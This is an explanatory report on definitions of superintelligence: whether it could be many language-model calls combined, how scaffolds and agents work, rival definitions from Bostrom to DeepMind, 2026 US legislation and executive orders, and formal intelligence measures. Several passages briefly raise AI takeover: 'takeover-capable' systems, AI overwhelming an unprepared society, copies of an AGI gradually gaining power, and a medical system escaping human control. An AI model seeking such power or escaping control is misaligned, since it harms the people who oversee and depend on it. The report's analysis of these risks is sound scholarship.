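# Is superintelligence many clever language-model calls combined, and is "extremely clever" a coherent definition of it?

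## The dispute and the terms it needs

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. It would exceed artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system about as capable as a typical human across most such tasks. Researchers have not agreed on how large the gap between superintelligence and humans must be or which humans to use for the comparison, and the wording of the definition is part of the dispute.

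People raise two objections to the idea of superintelligence and often treat them as one. The first, the composition claim, is that a superintelligence would be nothing more than a great many language-model calls combined, because today's AI products work by repeatedly sending text to a language model and getting text back. The second is that "superintelligent" seems to mean only "extremely clever", which critics find vague or circular, and that the phrase can't prove such a machine is possible, let alone dangerous.

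The two objections are independent. If an engineer combined ten thousand calls to a language model into a system that outperformed every lawyer, physicist and general at their own work, the composition claim would be true of that system. "Far more capable than humans" would still describe it, because the phrase concerns what a system can do and leaves open what it consists of. If someone concludes that the word "superintelligence" is hopelessly vague, it is just as vague when applied to a simulated brain as to a collection of software, so we can't infer from its vagueness how a superintelligence would be built.

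Someone can hold both objections only if their objection to the word "superintelligence" is a mild one, either that the word is vague or that using it doesn't amount to an argument. If the word had no meaning at all, the claim that "a superintelligence would be only model calls" would have no meaning either. The "only" in that claim can also imply more than a description of how the system is built. Concluding that a system is less capable or less worrying because it consists of model calls requires a separate argument.

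### One language-model call

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the function predicts text well. The largest openly published models have a trillion or more weights. After training, the developer freezes the weights and lets people use the model. A language-model call is one request to the model, which takes in text and generates text in response without changing the weights.

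The text reaches the model as tokens, chunks of a few characters each. A common English word is usually one token and a rare word several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which is an adjustable setting. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one would be drawn 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5, and its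 probability would approach 100% as T approached zero. At ordinary settings, the same question sent twice can get one right answer and one wrong one, and much of the engineering of large systems exploits this variation.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including both the question and the answer. Several commercial models accept about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. Only what is in the window or the weights can influence the answer. The model keeps no memory between calls. A chat product feels continuous because its software resends the relevant transcript with every new message.

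This makes the call a rather arbitrary unit. If a model is stopped after its thousandth token and the whole text is sent back in, the probabilities for every later token are the same as they would have been without the break. Ten calls that generate 1,000 tokens each can therefore be the same computation as one call that generates 10,000. The number of calls alone is not a reason to find one long call impressive and many short ones trivial.

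### From one call to thousands

A call on its own can only return text. To do anything else, developers put a scaffold around the model, which is ordinary software that determines which calls to make, passes text between them and gives them tools and memory. For example, if the model's output contains a request, in an agreed format, to run a test on a program, the scaffold detects the request, runs the test and pastes the result into the input of the next call. It provides memory by saving notes to a file and later putting the useful ones back into the context window.

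An agent is a model running in a loop. Each call produces an action, and the result goes into the next call, until the job is finished or the budget runs out. A multi-agent system is several agents that divide a task or check one another's work. The agents may all be the same model, differing only in the instructions and text each receives.

Users see very little of the chain of model calls between their request and the result. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes how its reporter typed a single request into a phone during a walk. OpenAI's coding agent Codex made a long chain of calls and had built a working website before the walk was over.

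The number of calls grows quickly when a system uses several agents. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company asks a multi-agent system to find out why a large program keeps failing. A lead agent splits the question into 15 lines of inquiry and assigns each to a separate agent. Each of these agents makes 80 calls as it reads files and runs tests, for a total of 1,200. Three reviewing agents then check each of the 15 findings, using 20 calls per review, which adds another 900. The lead agent makes 50 calls of its own, bringing the total to 2,150. If each call generates 500 tokens, the system writes over a million tokens, of which the company may read one page.

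The composition claim is narrower than it sounds, because the model's weights stay fixed throughout. If the agents train a new model, that model has its own weights. Calls to the old model helped produce it, but it is not a combination of those calls. A superintelligence made this way would still run through calls, but to a new model, perhaps one much better than any that exists now.

### Where the idea came from

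The idea of superintelligence started with machines that design better machines, which the British statistician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, sometimes cited as 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an intelligence explosion. He opens the essay by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

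The original definition already uses the word "clever", and this report later considers whether that makes it circular. The essay treats how to build the machine as a separate topic. Much of it concerns how a machine might store and retrieve meaning, with chapters on information retrieval and on cell assemblies, which are groups of nerve cells that fire together.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center in March 1993. In the abstract, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. No such machine existed when the thirty years ran out in 2023, though a defender could reply that Vinge had predicted only the means to create one. Vinge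 also listed several routes to superhuman intelligence, including the possibility that a large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up", so the idea that a superintelligence could be a combination of lesser parts dates back to at least 1993.

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the one-word term to a wide public, as Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026) recounts. Most later writers quote or adapt Bostrom's definition, which is roughly an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain.

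### Why the wording matters now

For decades the definition of superintelligence mattered mainly to theorists, but companies now use the word to raise money. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that superintelligence could arrive "in a few thousand days", as Scientific American reported. In January 2025 he wrote that the company was turning its aim beyond AGI to superintelligence, and the same year Meta named its main AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Even within the industry, the standard for superintelligence varies. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned of systems "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), which is a much higher standard than outperforming the best human.

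In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

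On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until new safety rules exist, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill counts an AI as a superintelligence if it "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. It also counts any AI that would be able to wipe out humanity or strip people of their power.

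This definition sets a much lower bar than the 2025 statement. It has "human" instead of "all humans" and "most" instead of "essentially all", and it omits "significantly". If "human" means an average adult, a prosecutor could argue that products already on sale qualify. The half about destroying humanity has no cleverness requirement, so it might cover a system that was excellent at designing pathogens and bad at everything else. Because prison terms are attached, the word's vagueness matters legally as well as philosophically.

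The main parties, leaving their arguments for later, are these:

- theorists in the line of Good and Bostrom, who treat superintelligence as a coherent possibility
- companies such as OpenAI and Meta, which name it as an aim
- campaigners and legislators who want to prohibit it, including the Future of Life Institute, Sanders and Casar
- researchers who expect advanced AI to look like a collection of services and not a single mind, of whom the engineer K. Eric Drexler is the best known
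- critics who think the vocabulary itself misleads regulators, such as Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*
- the Trump administration, which wants the phrase for all of AI

The administration's position differs from the others. On 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar presented their bill, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would replace "artificial" with "super", because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. According to Nautilus, Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of the field, had earlier worried that the name suggested something phony.

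A week later Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their communications, websites and reports, as far as the law permits. The full text, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "Super Intelligence" the existing statutory meaning of "artificial intelligence", which is a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. The order adds no new threshold, so a spam filter plausibly qualifies. In The Week's roundup of reactions, *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called the new name "just marketing".

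The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition that Congress could adopt. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) points out that only Congress can change the statute and that the order doesn't require the White House to publish the proposal. No separate legal definition had become public by 6 December 2026, when Giella was still giving the order's borrowed one. A new definition might not help much with the older question, because the order calls for wording that reflects the capabilities in its opening section, which is mostly praise for systems that already exist.

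The two senses are starting to appear in the same documents. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the new term mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a binding rule would probably need formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge in court. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicts that Congress will do the same, and will reserve "SI" for a large language model that has reached or is close to the "high bar" of superintelligence. No American statute yet defines that bar.

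## What the main definitions of superintelligence say

Anyone who wants to write that bar into a statute, or just to use the word the same way twice, has to settle four things:

- the comparison class, meaning the humans a system has to beat: typical people, the best experts or whole organisations
- the range of tasks on which it has to beat them
- the margin it has to win by
- the time and resources each side gets

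"Extremely clever" specifies none of the four. Suppose a program drafts contracts slightly better than an average lawyer and a thousand times faster. It seems extremely clever compared with one average lawyer who has a free afternoon, but mediocre compared with a good law firm that has a month.

Companies' definitions of AGI tend not to specify which humans the system is compared with. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that "humans" in definitions like this could mean the best human at each task, a randomly chosen human or an average one, and that people sometimes seem to mean all of humanity. The ambiguity is worse for superintelligence, because a system could be far more capable than an average adult and still far less capable than humanity as a whole.

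### One human as the rival

In his 2014 book, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field of interest, as quoted in the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of the book. The definition doesn't quantify "greatly" or specify which humans to compare against, and it includes nothing about time or resources.

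*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gave a stricter definition than the 2014 wording. It required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every field, including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. The difference matters because a system could greatly outperform a typical adult at chess, tax law and organic chemistry and still lose to a professional at each. Most people who quote the 2014 wording probably have the best humans in mind, but the wording doesn't specify them.

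The 1998 paper also leaves open what a superintelligence is made of. Bostrom says it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and he doesn't require it to be conscious. A system of language-model calls could therefore qualify if it counted as an "intellect".

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade performance and generality separately, so a program can be superhuman at one thing without counting as generally intelligent. They define superintelligence as the top level of performance combined with generality. A superintelligent system has to outperform even the best individual humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. The definition doesn't require any particular margin, so a system slightly better than the best expert in every field would qualify,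 while Bostrom would want a bigger lead.

Fletcher and Khan object that the scheme doesn't settle which tasks should count or how testers should sample them. This is a serious gap, because a system can look general if the list of tasks omits what it does badly.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, defines a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of "steering and prediction problem". The definition exempts problems that leave little room to improve on humans. Noughts and crosses is one such problem, because a careful child can already play it perfectly. MIRI, the research institute where both men work, elsewhere describes superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities". Taken literally, this description would exclude every machine, because none can surpass humans at noughts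 and crosses, but MIRI presumably has broader capacities in mind, such as science and war.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the two kinds of work in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*. Prediction is anticipating what will happen, and steering is choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. They compare the word "intelligence" to "engine", which covers rockets, electric motors and hamster wheels because of what these things do, regardless of what is inside them.

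Prediction is easier to measure than steering. A standard method scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who believes that rain has an 80% chance expects to score 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50, by saying 80%, but only about −0.64 by saying 95%. Their expected score is highest when they report what they believe. This gives "better at prediction" a definite meaning on any one set of questions. Steering has no equivalent measure, because an observer has to know what a system is aiming for before judging how well it did, and even two equally skilled generals, for example, aim for opposite results if they are on opposite sides of a war.

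### Whether firms already qualify

The economist Robin Hanson has remarked that firms are already superintelligences. A large aircraft manufacturer, for example, can design an airliner, which nobody could do alone. If he is right, people have lived alongside superintelligences for centuries, and anyone who fears a superintelligent machine has to explain why it would be more dangerous than a firm.

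Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his 1998 definition of superintelligence. He accepted that they can do things no individual can, but argued that they aren't intellects and that in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

The point about performance seems much stronger than the point about intellects. Anyone can check whether a firm is slow or clumsy at something, but saying that a firm isn't an intellect adds a condition about unity to the other four, and Bostrom doesn't give a test for it. But the point about performance works less well against a multi-agent AI system, which can have one agent hold the conversation while thousands of others work in the background.

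AISafety.info, a website that introduces people to AI risk, comes to a similar conclusion about firms. Firms come closest to what Bostrom's 2014 book calls collective superintelligence, in which many smaller minds form one system. But they far exceed individuals only on tasks that people can split into many pieces that one person can handle, and Bostrom used the term only for systems much more powerful than current human groups. Ten thousand employees can check ten thousand invoices in the time one employee takes to check one, but they are unlikely to play better speed chess than their best player.

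So Hanson's remark holds if the range of tasks is fairly narrow or if the firm has plenty of time. Bostrom, Morris and colleagues, and Yudkowsky and Soares all require a much wider range, which excludes today's firms.

The stock market also fails to qualify as a superintelligence, because it is superhuman at one kind of prediction and can't do much else. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it predicts short-term share prices far better than any individual can. An investor sometimes judges one company better than the market does, as when Warren Buffett bought into Bank of America in 2011 and made twelve billion dollars in six years, but almost nobody beats the market on most prices most of the time.

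### Beating everyone at once

Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about a machine that is smarter than humanity collectively, but they also use the term "superintelligence" for any AI that is better than each individual human at almost every mental task. An AI could spend a long time between these two thresholds, smarter than any living person but no match for eight billion people who have armies, laboratories and control of the power supply.

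Some people who work on AI risk now say "overwhelming superintelligence" when they mean the higher threshold, because they think "superintelligence" has become too weak. The word used to suggest something in a different category from humans, but people now apply it to models that are brilliant at some coding tasks and lose track of what they are doing on others. Those who use the longer term prefer a clumsy name for the dangerous kind of system because nobody will want it for marketing, so they won't have to spend years defending its meaning.

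Others reply that today's AI isn't a superintelligence under any of the traditional meanings, so advertisers' misuse of the word is no reason to give it up. A more substantive objection is that whether an AI is "overwhelming" depends on the state of the world as well as on the machine. An AI only slightly smarter than people might overwhelm a society with poor security and no warning, while a much smarter one might fail against a society that had prepared. Those who make this objection prefer the term "takeover-capable" AI, because takeover is what they worry about.

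The objection seems right. Whether a machine counts as "overwhelming" depends, in effect, on how well organised humanity is at the time. Someone planning defences may want that comparison, but it's a poor measure of a machine's capability, because a treaty or a good security patch could mean that the same machine no longer counts as a superintelligence.

It is also unclear what should count as one AI when comparing machines with humans. It could be a single chain of reasoning, every copy of the same weights, or everything that one company runs. A thousand moderately superhuman agents are separate rivals if they can't coordinate, but if they coordinate well, it makes more sense to compare their combined ability with the human ability that can be organised against them.

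### Tens of thousands of experts in 2010

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, avoids much of this by setting a very high bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI). A system must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources available in 2010. It must do this on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity, in about a tenth of the time or less. Against 20,000 experts, the system would have about a year to beat 200,000 person-years of work.

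The definition specifies a year because humans become more capable as their tools improve. With unlimited tools, they could meet any standard by building a superintelligence and having it do the task. If the humans in the comparison can use the AI being tested, they can match it by copying its answers, so it can never greatly exceed them. Any definition that compares a machine with "humans" without limiting their tools has this problem, including Bostrom's 2014 definition and the one in the Statement on Superintelligence.

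Genewein and colleagues add that the group in their definition wouldn't have enough resources to build a superintelligence first. History supports this, since in the decade after 2010, even with chips that kept improving, AI researchers got only as far as GPT-3, a language model that couldn't reliably multiply two-digit numbers. Bostrom's 2014 book contains a looser version of the same idea. It measures collective superintelligence against what groups could do in the early twenty-first century, because modern society might already look close to superintelligent next to a Stone Age one.

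The definition compares a superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts because a single superintelligence might itself consist of millions of copies of a model working in parallel. If the comparison were with one expert, someone would have to decide whether those copies counted as an individual or a group, and whether a group was allowed to win through numbers. With tens of thousands of experts on the other side, this hardly matters. The report also uses the best result the humans could achieve under any arrangement, from a lone genius to a team of the ideal size, so if committees write bad symphonies, the 
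standard for symphonies can still be set by a single composer.

Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is a superintelligence once it performs about as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This definition still works if people copy the AI's answers, because it requires the AI alone to match the combined group, not to outperform it by a large margin. They set it aside for two reasons. The threshold might be much higher, since humans working with AI could remain better than AI alone well past the point where AI beats unaided humans. They also think the word "obsolescence" is misleading, because people would still be needed to direct the system towards results that humans find worthwhile, even if they could no longer contribute any thinking.

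Nobody can run the DeepMind comparison, because it would require isolating tens of thousands of perfectly coordinated experts with 2010 computers for a decade. The report presents its definition as informal and lists measuring general intelligence above the human level as an unsolved problem. Still, an informal comparison with a fixed rival is much better than one where the rival changes during the argument. People can estimate what a field would achieve in ten years and say which part of the estimate they disagree about.

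### The companies' versions

Meta's usage is hard to fit into this scheme. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, quotes a July 2025 letter in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company wanted to bring "personal superintelligence to everyone" and let people direct it towards what they value. According to Osmonbekov (2026), he described it in August 2026 as an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf", with uses that include helping people sleep, train and bake. These descriptions cover who directs the system and when it runs, but not what it must outperform or by how much. A mediocre assistant that ran all the time would therefore fit both.

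*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) uses "superintelligence" in two ways. It starts with something close to the usual meaning, in which AGI matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes far beyond it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, then says the company is building "humanist superintelligence", which he describes as subordinate, controllable and mostly specific to one domain. His leading example is medicine, where he promises "expert level performance" across the full range of diagnosis, a much lower standard than going far beyond human performance.

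His evidence is stronger than his promise. MAI-DxO, a scaffold that coordinates calls to language models, reached 85% on diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors reached at most about 20%. The doctors, however, worked without the colleagues, textbooks and AI tools they could have used in an ordinary clinic. The result is still impressive, and it comes from the kind of combination that the composition claim is about. But the test covers only one part of one profession, and a standard that narrow would also make a chess program a "chess superintelligence".

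Suleyman also includes safety in his definition of humanist superintelligence, so a medical system that escaped human control would no longer qualify, even though its abilities would be the same. This is a reasonable statement of what Microsoft intends to build, but it isn't evidence that the company will manage to control what it builds.

### The same cases under each definition

The table leaves out Meta's version because it sets no standard to apply. The table covers only capability, so a firm doesn't fail a definition just because it isn't artificial, and each "no" comes with the main reason for it. The Suleyman column uses his domain-specific sense of the term.

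| Case | Bostrom | Morris and colleagues | Yudkowsky and Soares | Genewein and colleagues | "Overwhelming" | Suleyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No: range | No: range | No: range | No: range | No: range | Yes, in arithmetic |
| Chess engine | No: range | No: range | No: range | No: range | No: range | Yes, in chess |
| Large firm | No: range; not an intellect | No: range | No: range | No: about equal to the rival | No: part of humanity | Yes, in its own trade |
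| World science as a whole | No: range; not an intellect | No: range | No: range | No: range and speed | No: part of humanity | Yes, in science |
| Person using today's AI | No: range | No: range | No: range | No: range | No: margin | Yes, in some fields |
| Ten thousand copies of an AGI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No: comparison class | Disputed | Yes, in some fields |
| Today's best agent systems | No: range | No: range | No: range | No: range | No: range | Yes, in some fields |

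Most of the exclusions come from the requirement to perform well across a range of tasks. Without it, a desk calculator would be a superintelligence, since it does arithmetic faster and more accurately than anyone alive. Suleyman's domain-specific sense has no such requirement, which is why his column has so many yeses. Fletcher and Khan make the same point about AGI with Google's search engine, which for at least a decade has recalled more facts than any one person can, without anyone calling it AGI.

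World science has millions of researchers and 2026 equipment, so it should beat DeepMind's hypothetical group on a scientific problem if both have ten years. It would struggle to do so in one year, because some experiments can't be sped up and adding people doesn't shorten the time each of them needs to learn the subject. Outside science, it has no particular advantage at tasks such as negotiating a lease or comforting a child.

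Whether a person using AI counts as superintelligent depends on the AI. With today's tools, someone who knows no law can draft a decent contract, and a good mathematician can prove things that were out of reach two years ago, but neither becomes better than the best humans at nearly everything. A person consulting a superintelligence would qualify, as a pair with it, under almost any of these definitions, though the person might contribute very little.

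The case closest to the composition claim is ten thousand copies of an AGI. If each copy works at human speed but never sleeps, it works 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for an employee. Together the copies do roughly 44,000 working years of labour per year, well short of the 200,000 expert-years in the earlier example. Running them five times faster would close the gap in hours and would mostly require buying more computers, but it wouldn't turn workers of typical ability into experts.

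It is unclear whether the copies meet the other definitions. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, because current models are, so the copies might beat the best human experts in many fields but fall behind in others. Their performance also depends on how well they combine their work. Whether they count as an "overwhelming" superintelligence is disputed, because some people who use the term worry about this situation, where no single copy is threatening but the population gradually gains power.

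Today's agent systems don't meet DeepMind's standard because, according to Genewein and colleagues, current models aren't yet general enough. They may already meet it on individual problems. For example, Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI used AI to construct a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It's quite possible that tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology would have worked on that problem for the full ten years and failed.

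## Whether minds can be ranked as more or less intelligent

Every definition in that table assumes that one mind can be more capable than another overall, and "extremely clever" also assumes that cleverness comes in amounts. If abilities are separate and can't be combined into a total, asking whether a machine is cleverer than a person may make no more sense than asking whether a hospital is better than a bridge.

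The technology writer Kevin Kelly wrote in a 2017 article, *The Myth of Superhuman AI*, that "Intelligence is not a single dimension, so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept" (quoted by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective). Kelly added that human minds aren't general-purpose and that AI minds won't be either.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the more goals and environments it covers. They conclude that any single number for general intelligence is arbitrary, because there are vast numbers of possible goals and environments and no correct way to list or weight them. If someone built a model of general intelligence that gave a system a score of 3.56, someone else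 could build an equally plausible model that gave it a very different score.

Locating objects by sight in a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing, but it isn't obvious that this ability belongs on the same scale as solving word puzzles. Leaving vision out omits much of what human brains do, but including it requires someone to decide how much it counts relative to word puzzles. Humans also appear to have general intelligence partly because we choose the tests. We would fail tests that required detecting electric fields in water or working out a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

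Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one subject, in patterns that people don't show. A bizarre mistake is therefore weak evidence against a system's general ability. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, as optical illusions show. A high IQ score is also weak evidence for a machine's general ability, because IQ tests at best track broader abilities only in humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the sequence from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence.

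They show that no scale is uniquely correct, but some comparisons may come out the same on nearly every scale, and for those the choice of scale hardly matters. They accept this when they say that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

### No free lunch

Hoel goes further than Kelly and argues that superintelligence is definable but impossible. He appeals to David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no algorithm beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, because whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems, it loses on another.

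For example, suppose a predictor sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. A predictor that always repeats the second digit is right for four of the eight possible strings (000, 011, 100 and 111), and one that always guesses the opposite is right for the other four. Every other rule also gets exactly four right, because each opening pair can be followed by 0 or 1, and any guess matches one of them.

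This holds only if all eight strings count equally, and in the real world some patterns are much more common than others. If 000 and 111 together turn up half the time and the other six strings share the rest equally, the predictor that repeats the second digit is right two-thirds of the time and its opposite only one-third. The theorems are true, but one method can still be better than another in a world with regularities.

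Hoel concedes that the theorems cover all possibilities without weighting them by likelihood. He relies instead on a looser "principle" that adapting a brain or network to one kind of problem makes it worse at others. He argues that no single organism could withstand heat better than deep-vent bacteria and also be hardier than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He doubts that any one network could play perfect Go, tell a funny story, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers and plan world domination. He also cites a study of fairly simple game-playing AIs, none of which did well across all the games.

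The principle is plausible as a rule of thumb, but the limit it sets may be far above the human level. A reader replied under the post that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the theorems. The reader suggested that there may be a boundary beyond which getting better at some problems always means getting worse at others, and that humans could be a long way from it. A superintelligence also only has to be much better than people at Go, not perfect.

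The principle is even weaker when applied to a combination of systems. Hoel's claim is about one brain or one network, but a scaffold can send Go positions to a Go program and large numbers to a factoring program, so no single set of weights has to be good at both. Hoel first published the essay in 2017 and has since added that individual agents can now do well on many tasks without switching between modules. He expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

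### A formula for intelligence

If tasks don't all count equally, someone has to decide how much each one counts. The best-known attempt to do this without favouring human tasks is the Legg-Hutter score, from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). They informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then express each part of that definition mathematically.

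In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number indicating how well things are going, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a reward for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent learns this after a while and changes its guess.

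The score is:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ in E} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, including what earns a reward in it.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
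- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment in E.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

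Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they want to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58.

The formula gives the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Humans might not score especially well either, since much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input. The formula depends only on behaviour, so a vast collection of language-model calls would get the same score as a single mind that behaved identically.

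The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed, treats simpler ones as more probable, and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. AIXI isn't the best agent in every environment. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it has the highest weighted average score, so even the theoretical maximum of intelligence depends on how the environments are weighted.

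Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to compute K, and no program can do that for every input. The score has the same problem. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls it "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value, but we can never be sure it has reached it. A practical test would have to use a finite sample of environments.

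### When the weights decide the ranking

An example with three tasks shows how much the weights matter. The first set of weights corresponds to tasks whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. The second corresponds to a reference machine that needs one more bit to describe each of the last two tasks.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/2, 1/8, 1/16 |
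|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.4875 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8125 | 0.644 |

With the first weights, B beats A by 0.55 to 0.525. With the second, A beats B by 0.4875 to 0.40, although neither agent has changed. A wins whenever the first task's weight is more than 1.5 times the combined weight of the other two. Whether A or B ranks as more intelligent therefore depends on how much the first task matters.

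C does better than A and B on every task, so it ranks first under any positive weights. The same is true whenever one system dominates another, meaning that it does at least as well on every task and better on some. When neither system dominates, a close ranking can depend entirely on the weights.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, investigated how far the choice of reference machine can distort the Legg-Hutter score. Changing the machine changes the complexity of every environment by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be very large. In one of their constructions, an agent earns either the maximum reward forever or nothing forever, depending on its first action. They choose the weights so that this environment counts for 99.9% of the total. An agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that starts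 with the wrong action scores below 0.001, however well it would do in other environments.

Leike and Hutter use constructions like this to prove that AIXI can score close to the minimum under some reference machines, and that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum under others. They regard these machines as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They expected simple machines to give similar results for highly intelligent agents. That may well be right, but someone still has to judge which machines are simple enough.

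Economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to giving simple environments more weight. They know of no serious reason to think simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they point out that people differ enormously over what "simple" means. Almost all decision theorists agree that people should reject dominated options, but they have no single best method for choosing among the rest. The same difficulty arises in choosing between agents A and B.

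Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other if the tasks include every computable environment. For any agent, however bad, there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes a better agent for doing something else. Similarly, someone who answered "banana" to every exam question would outscore an expert if the exam gave full marks only for doing that.

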